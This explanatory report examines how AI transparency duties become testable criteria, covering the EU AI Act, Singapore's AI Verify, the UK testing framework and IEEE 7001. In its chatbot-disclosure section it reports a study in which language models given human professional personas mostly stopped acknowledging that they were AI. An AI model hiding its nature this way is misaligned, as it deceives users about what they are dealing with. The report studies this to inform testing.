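# How transparency obligations for AI systems are turned into tests

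## What a transparency obligation asks for and how it can be tested

A transparency obligation is a duty to make information about an AI system or its output available to someone. Some of these duties are law and others are voluntary, and they cover different things. A company that runs a chatbot may have to tell people that they are talking to a machine. A company whose software produces images may have to mark them so that viewers or other software can recognise them as artificial. A bank that refuses a loan on the advice of a model may have to explain the decision to the applicant. The developer of a model may have to document what data went into it, what it is for and where it fails. Some rules also require a developer to test its system for bias or dangerous abilities, and to publish the results or give them to an authority. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues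 proposed in 2019, did much to establish the practice of publishing test results alongside a model. These short documents report how well a model performs under different conditions and for different groups of people, and describe its intended uses.

Two concerns lie behind most of these duties. *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (Giardini, Fischer and Fritz, 2024), which compares 11 rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, calls them the resemblance concern (is this a machine?) and the opacity concern (how does the machine work?). Notices and marks address resemblance, while explanations, documentation and test results address opacity. All 11 rulebooks required some technical disclosure, but the level of detail and the format they required varied widely.

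Many transparency obligations are disclosure mandates, which require information but don't prescribe a way to test it. A testing framework publicly sets out the criteria, methods and evidence for checking a system or its maker.

### Official documents define transparency differently

Testing for transparency requires knowing what counts as transparency, and official documents disagree on that. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, assesses seven of these documents against 24 criteria. They are the EU's 2024 AI Act, the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, an OECD classification framework, two German assessment guides, and two international standards, ISO/IEC 22989 on AI vocabulary and IEEE 7000 on ethics in system design. At least two of the researchers rated each document, and a larger group settled disagreements.

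Five of the seven documents clearly propose telling users that a system uses AI. IEEE 7000 is unclear on this, and ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, has no such requirement, so a test based on it would not check whether a chatbot tells users that it uses AI. All seven documents name users as an audience for the information, but only the AI Act and VDE SPEC 90012, one of the German guides, clearly name regulators or public authorities. A test based on the OECD framework might therefore produce nothing that a regulator could use.

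Genovesi and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to drafters who list measures and leave readers to infer from them what transparency means. The ratings took a good deal of judgement. The researchers marked 25 of the 168 entries in their table as unclear, and they describe the work as a pilot study. It is also a little unfair to fault a vocabulary standard for leaving out a duty that belongs in a law. Still, the comparison supports the modest conclusion that the word "transparency" cannot serve as a test criterion until somebody breaks it down.

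### From duty to test in four steps

That breaking down has a regular shape, whoever does it:

1. A duty states what someone owes, usually in general words.
2. A checkable criterion turns the duty into a question with a definite answer.
3. Evidence or a measurement supplies the answer.
4. Disclosure takes the information, or the result of the check, to a recipient.

Most of the difficulty lies in turning the legal duty into a criterion that can be tested. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that any requirement that exists only in law "remains a general principle" until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks. For transparency, that means notices, system descriptions and logs with specific fields, which a reader can compare across products.

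*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's obligations for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, splits each into smaller ones, and attaches a way of verifying each of those. Some are verified by process checks, which the paper calls "controls". These establish, mostly from documents, whether an organisation has met a criterion. Others are verified by technical tests, which the paper simply calls "tests" and which measure something on the AI system or its output. Of the eight checks listed under transparency, six are process checks, which mostly involve inspecting what an organisation has written down or put on a screen. The other two are technical tests, and both concern explanations of a model's individual outputs.

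For example, the AI Act requires that users know they are talking to a machine. This duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the Act does not prescribe a technique for meeting it.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) partly specify what a checkable criterion would look like. One prominent notice before the first exchange will probably be enough in most cases. A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is an invisible watermark, a vague label such as "assistant", or a line saying that services on the website use AI. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks. A tester can draw at least two criteria from this, namely whether a plain statement appears before the conversation starts and whether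 the system answers truthfully when a user asks about its nature.

A tester can settle the question about the opening statement with a process check, by looking at the interface or at the provider's screenshots and design documents. Buscemi and colleagues also classify this notice as a matter for a process check.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a suite of benchmarks for language models built around the AI Act, measures truthful answers by running a model through a set of scenarios and reporting the share in which it denies being human. Results of this kind depend heavily on the test conditions. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 models with downloadable weights four questions about the source and limits of their expertise, and collected 19,200 answers. With neutral instructions or none, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8 to 99.9% of answers.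 When the instructions gave them a human profession, the average fell to 36.2%, with 60.1% for a financial advisor and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. In a separate run with the neurosurgeon, adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the share from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first barely changed it.

These rates do not measure how often the model would breach the European duty. Diep asked questions such as how the model had acquired its knowledge, never directly whether it was an AI, and tried only one wording for each profession. Another language model graded the answers, though it agreed with Diep's own labels in 168 of 177 cases. With a banner above the chat window, users would know they were talking to an AI whatever the model said. The results still matter for regulation, because a tester who examines the model without a persona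 can record a nearly perfect score for a product that usually conceals that it is an AI once the company deploying it has given it a persona. A usable criterion therefore has to specify the instructions under which the test runs.

A test also needs a pass mark. The Commission's guidance on chatbots gives no percentage, so a provider that scored 97% would not know whether it had complied.

A perfect score doesn't show that users understood the information. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes, among its transparency measures, an evaluation of whether the information given to users "produces adequate understanding". For the chatbot, this would mean letting people use it and then asking what they think they were talking to. Such a study is slower and more expensive than taking a screenshot, but it comes closest to testing the stated duty that users must know what they are talking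 to.

In this example, the last step involves two audiences. The user receives the notice, while a market surveillance authority is more interested in the evidence that the notice exists and works. This authority is the national body that checks products against EU law, and it can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, providers determine for themselves what counts as adequate compliance with this duty, taking the guidelines into account. Until an authority gets involved, the provider in effect both sets the criterion and gathers the evidence, and the authority may later disagree with both.

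### Performance requirements and fixed specifications

A criterion can be a performance requirement, which states the result and leaves the means open, or a fixed specification, which states the means. An example of a performance requirement is that people must notice, before the first exchange, that they are dealing with a machine. An example of a fixed specification is that the words "You are talking to an AI system" must appear above the input field, in type no smaller than that of the conversation.

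Anyone can check the specification in a minute, and two checkers will reach the same answer. But it becomes outdated as technology changes, since a rule about input fields is useless for a voice assistant, and a company can follow it to the letter without informing anybody. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of looking past notices that appear everywhere. A performance requirement still applies when the technology changes, and it directly addresses the duty's purpose of informing people. However, somebody must still decide how to measure the result and what level is enough, and different people may decide differently.

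The EU AI Act, for example, requires the marking of AI-generated content to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) objects that the Act names no technique and doesn't define any of the four qualities operationally, and calls this neutrality a structural compliance problem. That seems too hard on the legislators, who deliberately left the detail to standards and codes because marking techniques change quickly. But providers do have a practical problem, because their engineers can't test a marking for these qualities until someone specifies a measurement method and a threshold for each.

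Rules in force often mix the two forms. The Commission's list of inadequate chatbot notices, for instance, does not prescribe a technique but rules out the easiest ways of complying in name only.

### Who makes the rules, and who receives the information

Rule-makers have four main tools, and each tends to supply a different part of the chain. A statute creates the duty and the penalty and usually stays general. A standard is a technical document, agreed in a standards body, that supplies criteria and methods. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A code of practice under the AI Act is voluntary, but its signatories can use it to show compliance, while other companies have to do so by other means and can expect more questions. A voluntary framework, such as Singapore's AI Verify, offers criteria and tests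 with no legal duty behind them.

Legally binding frameworks are not always more precise than voluntary ones. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, compared eight policy frameworks as they stood in 2024. It gives the legal status of seven. The AI Act was binding, a US executive order (since revoked) was partly binding, and the other five were voluntary. The paper found that the eight frameworks often called for technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports, but gave little detail on what any of these should contain.

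What they should contain depends on who is going to read them. Suppose that a firm buys software to rank job applicants. The possible recipients are then:

- the user, here the recruiter who reads the ranking and needs to know what a score means and when to distrust it;
- the affected person, here the applicant, who may never see the software but wants to know that the firm used it and why she ranked low;
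- the business customer, here the firm itself (a "deployer" in the AI Act's vocabulary), or a company that builds its own product on top of the software, either of which needs to know the system's limits;
- the regulator, who has to decide whether anyone broke the law;
- the auditor, an outside organisation that checks the system or its documents and may need access that nobody else gets;
- the public, including journalists and researchers, who see only what somebody publishes.

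One document is unlikely to serve all six. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues that treating transparency as a property of the system in isolation leads to "tokenistic disclosures" without any particular purpose. Its example is a rejected job candidate who asks why. The answer depends on the acceptance criteria, the competing candidates and human decisions, so a description of the algorithm covers only part of it. An accuracy figure that satisfies an auditor may not help the candidate understand the rejection.

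### Testing a disclosure and disclosing a test

Testing and transparency can meet in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both end with somebody receiving information.

One kind of test checks the disclosure itself: whether the notice appears, whether software can still read the mark after someone has cropped the image, whether the documentation has the required contents, and whether readers understand the disclosure. The quality of the AI system hardly matters, so a chatbot that gives terrible advice passes if it clearly discloses that it is a chatbot.

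In the other, the AI system itself is tested, and transparency means passing on the result. The tester measures whether hiring software favours one group of applicants, or whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the law or framework determines who sees the findings. Even a flawless disclosure can mislead if the test was poor. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore proposes that companies which rely on benchmark scores to show compliance should also disclose how hard the questions were, whether they had leaked into the model's training data, who wrote the hardest ones and when anyone last updated the set. The questions themselves could stay secret, since publishing them would spoil them. The paper concedes that transparency is "a weak governance instrument", but considers it a precondition for stronger ones because outsiders can challenge a bad test only if they can see how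 it worked.

Some transparency frameworks mainly test the disclosure or the process behind it. These are Singapore's AI Verify, the IEEE 7001 standard together with the European rules for high-risk AI, the European rules on marking AI-generated content, and the labelling laws of China and California. Others mainly concern tests of the system and who learns the results. These are New York City's bias audits for hiring software, China's security assessment of generative AI services, the European evaluation reports for general-purpose models, and the frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois. This grouping is rough, since AI Verify, for example, also includes technical tests of the system.

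## Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework that companies can use to check and report on their own AI systems. Two Singaporean agencies developed it: the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the technology and media sectors, and the Personal Data Protection Commission. They launched it as a pilot in May 2022 and made its software open source in June 2023. Since May 2025, the framework has covered generative AI as well as models that classify or predict. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now publishes most of the material.

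Before AI Verify, Singapore had issued voluntary guidance. Its 2019 Model AI Governance Framework advised companies on using AI responsibly, and a self-assessment checklist followed in 2020. Meanwhile, the European Union had begun drafting binding rules that would also apply to companies outside Europe. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an analysis written about a year after the launch, Singapore considered itself too small to set the rules for everyone else, so it built on principles that already had international support.

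In *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), the Ministry of Communications and Information said that companies in the pilot would test their own systems, that the framework did not define ethical standards, and that a system could still be biased or unsafe after testing. The pilot was meant to let companies support claims about their systems with evidence in a common format.

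### How the checklist works

The current AI Verify checklist, from 2025, has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth together with social and environmental well-being. Each principle has one or more outcomes, each outcome has one or more processes that should achieve it, and each process has a description of the evidence that would show it is in place.

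For example, outcome 1.6 is that people outside the company can report harm caused by its AI system. The process is to set up a reporting channel, and the evidence is a document that describes the channel. Someone at the company then ticks Yes, No or N/A and can add an explanation in a box marked "elaboration".

The checklist contains 112 processes. Only five are technical tests, which use values from a testing tool as evidence, and these fall under explainability, safety, robustness and fairness. All the transparency items are process checks, so a company can complete the transparency part without testing its chatbot, labels or notices.

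### The transparency items

The PDF version of the checklist lists 13 transparency processes. Item 1.1.3 applies only to generative AI and the others apply to all systems.

| Item | What the company should do | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 | Write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers | The policy document |
| 1.1.2 | Tell relevant stakeholders that its products or services use AI | Correspondence in which it told them |
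| 1.1.3 | Use labels or disclaimers so that users know when they are dealing with AI and where content comes from | Documents on the labels, watermarks or other disclosure, which may draw on interviews with users or observation of them |
| 1.1.4 | Tell users and affected people which factors led to a decision, and whether a machine made it partly or completely | Messages giving the factors, such as "You are being shown this product because you bought this item" |
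| 1.1.5 | Consult end users early in development | Communication with users at that stage |
| 1.1.6 | Report publicly on accuracy, intended uses, limitations and risks | A model card, system card or report |
| 1.2.1 | Tell users the system's purpose, intended use and intended response | Communication with users, such as a model card and data card |
| 1.3.1 | Follow data protection law | An internal policy requiring this |
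| 1.4.1 | Publish a privacy policy that covers personal data in the AI system | The policy on the company's website |
| 1.5.1 | Have a process for telling users about incidents | "Documentary evidence of communication plan" |
| 1.6.1 | Have a process for reporting harm, with protection for whistleblowers | Documents on how users and outsiders can report |
| 1.7.1 | Publish general information on how it develops, uses and governs AI | Communication with the public, such as a web page |
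| 1.7.2 | Publish model or system cards where the public interest warrants it or where they would build trust | A system card on the website |

The evidence required is often weaker than the process it is meant to demonstrate. A company that has a plan for announcing incidents satisfies item 1.5.1, even if it has disclosed none of its past incidents. Whistleblower protection appears in the process for item 1.6.1 but not in the evidence. The evidence for item 1.1.4 covers the factors behind a decision but not whether a machine made it. Four of the 13 items accept purely internal documents, seven accept "external / internal correspondence", and only the two items under outcome 1.7 specify external correspondence. The six items under outcome 1.1 apply only "where possible", for instance where disclosure would not compromise intellectual property.

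Item 1.1.3 is the most ambitious of the 13. Users should learn that AI generated the content, that it may contain errors, and that there is no human behind it they could form a relationship with. To find out whether users have understood, the checklist suggests interviewing people about how they think the system works, giving test subjects a questionnaire after they use it, and recording people using it to note behaviour that reveals a misunderstanding.

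The maker of a companion chatbot could let 40 people talk to it for 20 minutes and then ask them who wrote the replies. If nine believe that an employee wrote some of them, the label has failed for those nine, even though it was on the screen the whole time. But the checklist presents these methods only as examples, and it sets no minimum number of participants or share who must answer correctly. The maker could tick Yes with nine confused users out of 40, or without asking any users.

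Some of the more demanding work appears under other principles. One safety item includes measuring how reliable watermarks are, and one accountability item includes testing whether user instructions are adequate. The company again answers both with documents it produces itself.

Item 1.1.6 comes closest to a published test report. Where applicable, the document should cover:

- accuracy,
- confidence scores,
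- intended use cases,
- limitations,
- the risk assessment,
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave,
- the origin and history of the training data and of generated data.

The 2023 checklist had only the first five of these, and they were for end users. The addition of red-teaming results is significant because companies have good reason to keep them private. Under this item, a company could still report 94% accuracy without naming the data it used or saying how accuracy varied between groups of people. The process also calls for public reporting, but the evidence for it is "communication with stakeholders", so a company that sent the document only to its business customers could argue that it had done enough.

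The website counter in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* shows 15 transparency checks, while the PDF lists 13. The website probably counts a separate version of the checklist for generative AI, because for seven of the 11 principles its figure equals the number of items in the PDF that apply to generative AI. That would not explain the two extra transparency checks, since all 13 transparency items in the PDF apply to generative AI. The reason for the difference remains unclear.

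A company can reuse some of this evidence elsewhere. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* matches the checklist to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how organisations manage AI. It pairs transparency outcomes 1.1 to 1.5 with the standard's section A.8, which covers user documentation, external reporting, incidents and information for interested parties. The crosswalk follows the numbering of an older checklist. It also matches only headings, so a company can't use it to determine whether a particular document would satisfy an ISO auditor.

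### What the software measures

The AI Verify toolkit runs the technical tests for models that classify or predict. A company loads its model and a test dataset into the software on its own computers, so it does not have to send either one elsewhere. The tests are black-box, meaning the software feeds inputs to the model and examines only its outputs. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the standard report templates include technical tests for the principles of explainability, fairness and robustness.

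The explainability test calculates feature contributions, which show how much each piece of input data changed a model's prediction. It uses SHAP, an open-source method based on a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among players.

Suppose that a bank's model uses only income and loan amount. It predicts a 20% risk of default for the average applicant and 50% for Ms Tan. SHAP has to divide the difference of 30 percentage points between the two features. With Ms Tan's income alone, the prediction rises from 20% to 30%, and adding her loan amount takes it to 50%. In this order, income contributes 10 points and the loan amount 20. With her loan amount alone, the prediction rises to 36%, and adding her income contributes the other 14 points. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP takes the average:

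- Income: (10 + 14) / 2 = 12 points
- Loan amount: (20 + 16) / 2 = 18 points

The two contributions add up to 30 points, as they should. The bank could now tell Ms Tan that the size of the loan counted against her more than her income did.

The toolkit describes the model as a whole by combining the contributions across all predictions, ignoring plus and minus signs. Suppose that for a second applicant, income lowers the predicted risk by 16 points and the loan amount raises it by 4. The average size of the contribution over both applicants is 14 points for income and 11 for the loan amount. With the signs included, income would average minus 2 points and look almost irrelevant.

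These figures describe how the model calculates its predictions but don't show whether those predictions are right. They also depend on how the software fills in the missing feature, which is a problem when features are correlated, as income and loan size usually are. The chart for the whole model would not tell Ms Tan why the bank turned her down. To explain that, the bank needs the figures for her own application and has to send them to her, which item 1.1.4 covers.

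The robustness test adds noise to the test data and compares the model's accuracy before and after. The fairness test compares error rates between groups, such as men and women. The company chooses the measure for this comparison with the help of a decision tree.

### The report and who sees it

AI Verify Foundation's *Summary Report Binary Classification Model for Credit Risk* (2023) is a 71-page sample report on a fictional lender, using invented data. It opens with a summary page, followed by a section on each principle with charts, a list of the criteria the company has not met, an interpretation and recommendations. An annex reproduces every process check with the company's answer and elaboration.

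The fictional lender answered Yes to 32 of the 85 process checks, No to 29 and N/A to 24. Of the eight transparency checks in that version, it answered Yes to three, No to three and N/A to two. It had not published a privacy policy covering the AI system, told applicants which factors led to a decision, or explained the system's purpose and intended use to users. These would be serious gaps for a real lender. The report's recommendation is that the company "can consider" asking users whether they receive enough information.

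In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data. The report describes this drop as large and lists ways to improve the model. But its summary page shows all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished them. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for a pass.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that AI Verify has no pass or fail. In the fairness test, the gap between men and women on one measure was 0.04, where zero is ideal, and the report recommends no further action if the company finds the gap acceptable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA intended at the time of the pilot to add thresholds for particular contexts later. For generative AI, the 2025 checklist still lets people such as the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team decide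 whether scores are good enough.

The company also decides who sees the report. In 2022, the government described the readers as developers, management and business partners. Users can design a report page by page or start from a template, but only an unmodified report that follows the framework counts as an AI Verify Report. This rule gives business partners who receive such a report some protection against the company selecting flattering results.

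The sample also advises companies on what to withhold. Its chart of feature contributions lists eight features, including age, gender and race. If publishing the features would reveal confidential information, the company may group them into more general, "non-sensitive" categories. This is a reasonable way to protect a trade secret, but a lender could also use it to put gender and race under a label like "applicant details". An applicant would then miss the most important information on the chart, which is how much gender and race contributed.

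### Additions for generative AI

The original toolkit could not test generative models, so the foundation offers Project Moonshot, an open-source tool that benchmarks and red-teams language models and the applications built on them. Singapore has also tried to work out how to test whole applications, since a hospital's summarising tool can fail in ways that a test of the underlying model would not reveal.

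In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the results. Unlike AI Verify, the pilot required an outside firm to do the testing and allowed only technical tests, not checks of process compliance.

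The organisations chose which risks to test. Inaccuracy concerned them most, followed by breaches of rules specific to their use case and by unsafe content. Inadequate transparency towards users ranked last of the eight risks in the report's chart. That may be partly because 12 of the 17 applications were for internal use, where staff presumably know they are using AI. The low ranking is still a sign that organisations are unlikely to test for transparency when they choose their own tests.

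Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Most testers used a language model to grade the answers, usually with people checking the grades. Even a standard measure, such as "faithfulness" to source documents, could mean different things. It can measure whether the documents support an answer or only whether they don't contradict it, so an answer with invented details could fail the first version and pass the second.

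At Changi General Hospital, the application summarised medical reports and recommended when patients should return for a check-up. Besides comparing the final text with an expert's version, the testing firm separately checked the facts the model had extracted, then ran them through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether the recommendation followed. Testing the two steps separately makes it easier to find where an error arose.

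Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, and most used only a few hundred cases, so they could easily miss rare failures. If an application gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, a test with 300 cases has about a 26% chance of catching at least one.

The pilot produced useful lessons about how to test. However, IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results, so the public cannot judge from the pilot's report how well the 17 applications performed.

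IMDA put these lessons into its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models. It consulted on a draft in 2025 and published version 1.0 in January 2026. The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. It explains how to test the application's output first and then its components, such as the filters. It also introduces something like a pass mark, which each organisation sets for itself because a medical application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries.

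The kit supports the parts of AI Verify that deal with harmful output and bias. None of the five risks it covers is a lack of transparency, so the transparency items are still assessed from documents. Moonshot does grade results, though. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows an overall rating, on a scale from A to E, for a test of data disclosure. This rating is easier for an outsider to understand than anything in the AI Verify report.

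In 2024 Singapore also announced safety labels for generative AI applications, to give users basic information about them. The plan may have led to the guidelines for chatbot "infocards" that IMDA published in July 2026. Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026) describes the infocards as a way to help consumers use generative AI chatbots. Such cards would reach ordinary users, who are unlikely to see an AI Verify report.

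The latest additions date from 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA introduced a testing guide for AI agents and an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and their testers have to look at more than the final answer. The guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. The accreditation scheme, which is for third-party testers according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*, meets a request from participants in the 2025 pilot.

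### Is it only paperwork?

The obvious objection to AI Verify is that a company checking its own documents shows only that the documents exist, and users may be no better informed than before. A company could write a communication policy, a communication plan and a data protection policy, and tick Yes for each, without telling anyone anything.

AI Verify is voluntary, and its supporters can reasonably argue that companies would be less willing to take part if they had to hand over their models and data. Self-testing doesn't require this, and it still produces a report in a standard format that a customer can demand before signing a contract. An honest No on the checklist also shows the company where it falls short. The foundation intends the checklist for external auditors as well, who can ask for the documents behind each Yes.

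This defence works better for the technical tests than for transparency. A robustness test can produce results that embarrass the company running it, as the sample report shows. The transparency items are unlikely to do so, because the company judges its own documents and can usually satisfy an item by producing a document. The exceptions are items such as 1.4.1 and 1.7.2, where the evidence is a web page anyone can read. Item 1.1.3 could be another if the company actually interviewed users and published the results.

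It is hard to say whether customers demand the reports, because there is little public evidence of uptake. Ten companies, including Google, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines, had tested the framework or given feedback by its launch in 2022. The 2025 pilot attracted 33 organisations, and more than 60 companies commented on the starter kit. These figures show interest in AI testing, but none is a count of companies that have completed the AI Verify checklist or shown a report to a customer. In 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum thought that AI Verify would probably need greater recognition and adoption to succeed, and there is little public evidence that it has gained either.

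The objection is therefore largely right about transparency. Accredited testers could make the technical results more credible, but the company would still decide who sees them.

### The United Kingdom's testing framework and published records

The British government has separated testing from publication. In June 2025, a network of testers from across government published a beta version of its AI Testing Framework for public bodies that build or buy AI. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), presents the framework as a shared baseline that departments can adapt. Like AI Verify, the framework has 11 principles, but its principles concern how to test, such as matching the tests to the context and watching for changes over time.

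Under the framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, testers assess transparency by verifying audit trails and documents such as model cards and algorithmic transparency records. For explainability, they can also check whether users understand the explanations. The framework is explicitly "not a checklist" and gives departments more freedom than AI Verify does, so different departments' results may be harder to compare.

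The transparency records come from a separate scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires central government departments to publish a record for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly, with some exemptions. The record follows a template and explains what the tool does, why the department uses it, what data it relies on and how people oversee it. The scheme does not test whether the record is accurate, but a journalist or a benefit claimant can read the record and challenge it, which they can't do with an AI Verify report that a company does not publish.

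## Transparency standards: IEEE 7001 and the European rules for high-risk AI

AI Verify's checklist allows only Yes, No or N/A for each transparency process. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5. It dates from 2021 and applies to all autonomous systems, including care robots, driverless cars, chatbots and software that recommends loans. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to disclose how well their systems performed in tests, but it has no scale for grading transparency. The European standards that should make the disclosure requirement checkable are late, and the one on transparency was still a draft in October 2026.

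### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that became the standard. The drafters listed properties that a system can have, such as a user manual or a data log, because transparency cannot be measured like a physical quantity such as energy consumption. An assessor only has to determine whether each property is "demonstrably present".

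The properties depend on who needs the information. The standard has a separate scale for each of five groups:

- end users, who want to know what the system is doing and why;
- the general public and bystanders, who need to recognise a machine as a machine and know what data it collects about them;
- safety certification agencies, which need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system;
- accident investigators, who have to reconstruct what happened;
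- lawyers and expert witnesses, who draw on all of this and on records of how the company manages quality and ethical risks.

The table gives the levels for two of the groups, in the draft's abbreviated version for robots.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident and can play it back |
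| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements, with dates and times |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's last action in displayed or spoken text | Level 2, with the log in an open or industry-standard format and high-level decisions included |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | Level 3, with the reasons for the high-level decisions |
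| 5 | Not defined | Level 4, with tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the lower ones. For users, a manufacturer doesn't have to meet the lower levels to reach a higher one, and may offer an interactive guide instead of a manual.

The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time already offered and made the higher levels more demanding. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were still research topics in robotics. A robot with a language model can now fluently answer the questions these levels cover, but it may not give the real reason for its behaviour. The standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of an action, so an invented reason would not qualify. An assessor who checked only that the function exists would miss this problem. They would need to compare the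 robot's explanations with a log of its decisions, which is available only if the robot also scores well on the investigators' scale.

### Scoring a robot teddy bear

Manufacturers can use IEEE 7001 in two ways. A System Transparency Assessment scores an existing system, while a System Transparency Specification sets the levels a new system should reach, so that its designers can plan for them.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that connects to the internet, talks through a chatbot, recognises faces with cameras in its eyes and crawls.

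| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents covers the risks, protection against hacking and the deletion of personal data. An interactive online guide serves parents and children. |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes from sleep mode. |
| Certification agencies | 2 | The bear has a certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see descriptions of the system and how the manufacturer validated it. |
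| Accident investigators | 2 | The bear logs its sensor inputs, the commands it receives and its movements. |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The manufacturer has carried out an ethical risk assessment and can make it available. |

The investigators' score assumes that the designers added a data log to the bear, as the ethical risk assessment recommended. The original bear had no log, so an accident would have been almost impossible to investigate, and it would have scored 0. To reach level 3, the log would also have to record decisions, such as the decision to crawl towards a child, and follow an open or industry standard.

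The scores for users are less informative. The toy's manual explains to parents how to reduce the risk that a child comes to believe the bear cares about them. The bear earns level 1 because this manual exists, whether or not any parent has read it.

IEEE 7001 has a very low threshold for compliance. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one of the five groups, so a robot whose only transparency measure is a user manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want companies to report the result for every group. They leave the choice of levels for each product to an ethical risk assessment.

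In one example specification, a fictional company called nextVac plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. It sets level 3 for accident investigators, so the robot must log its high-level decisions. It rejects levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The company has to write down this reasoning, so a hospital that disagrees can challenge it before anyone builds the robot.

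### A vocabulary for disclosure

ISO/IEC 12792 is an international standard from 2025. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, gives the standard's subject as a "transparency taxonomy of AI systems". The standard lists the information an organisation might disclose about an AI system, explains what each item means and relates the items to the needs of different readers. It has no levels and no pass mark, so nobody can use it alone to test whether a system is transparent enough.

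A shared vocabulary is still useful to a tester. Suppose a hospital asks two suppliers about the limitations of their software. One lists the patient groups it never tested the software on, and the other lists the computers the software won't run on. Both have answered the question, but the hospital can't compare their answers. With agreed terms, it could ask both suppliers for the same information.

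### What Article 13 requires

The AI Act's strictest rules for systems on the market apply to high-risk AI. This category includes systems for uses listed in the Act, for example in recruitment, education and law enforcement. It also includes AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as MRI scanners.

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions for use. In the Act's 2024 text, these have to contain:

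- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested and validated the system and which the deployer can expect, including the accuracy metrics and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect these levels;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system's use or misuse could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk;
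- where applicable, the system's technical means of providing information that helps to explain its output;
- where appropriate, its performance for the specific people or groups on whom it will be used;
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data and other relevant information about the training, validation and test data;
- where applicable, information that helps deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately;
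- changes to the system and its performance that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and the necessary maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

The most important disclosure for testing is the system's levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, because the provider must pass on test results to report them. Robustness means that the system keeps working despite errors and disturbances. Article 13 sets no minimum for these levels, but Article 15 requires them to be "appropriate".

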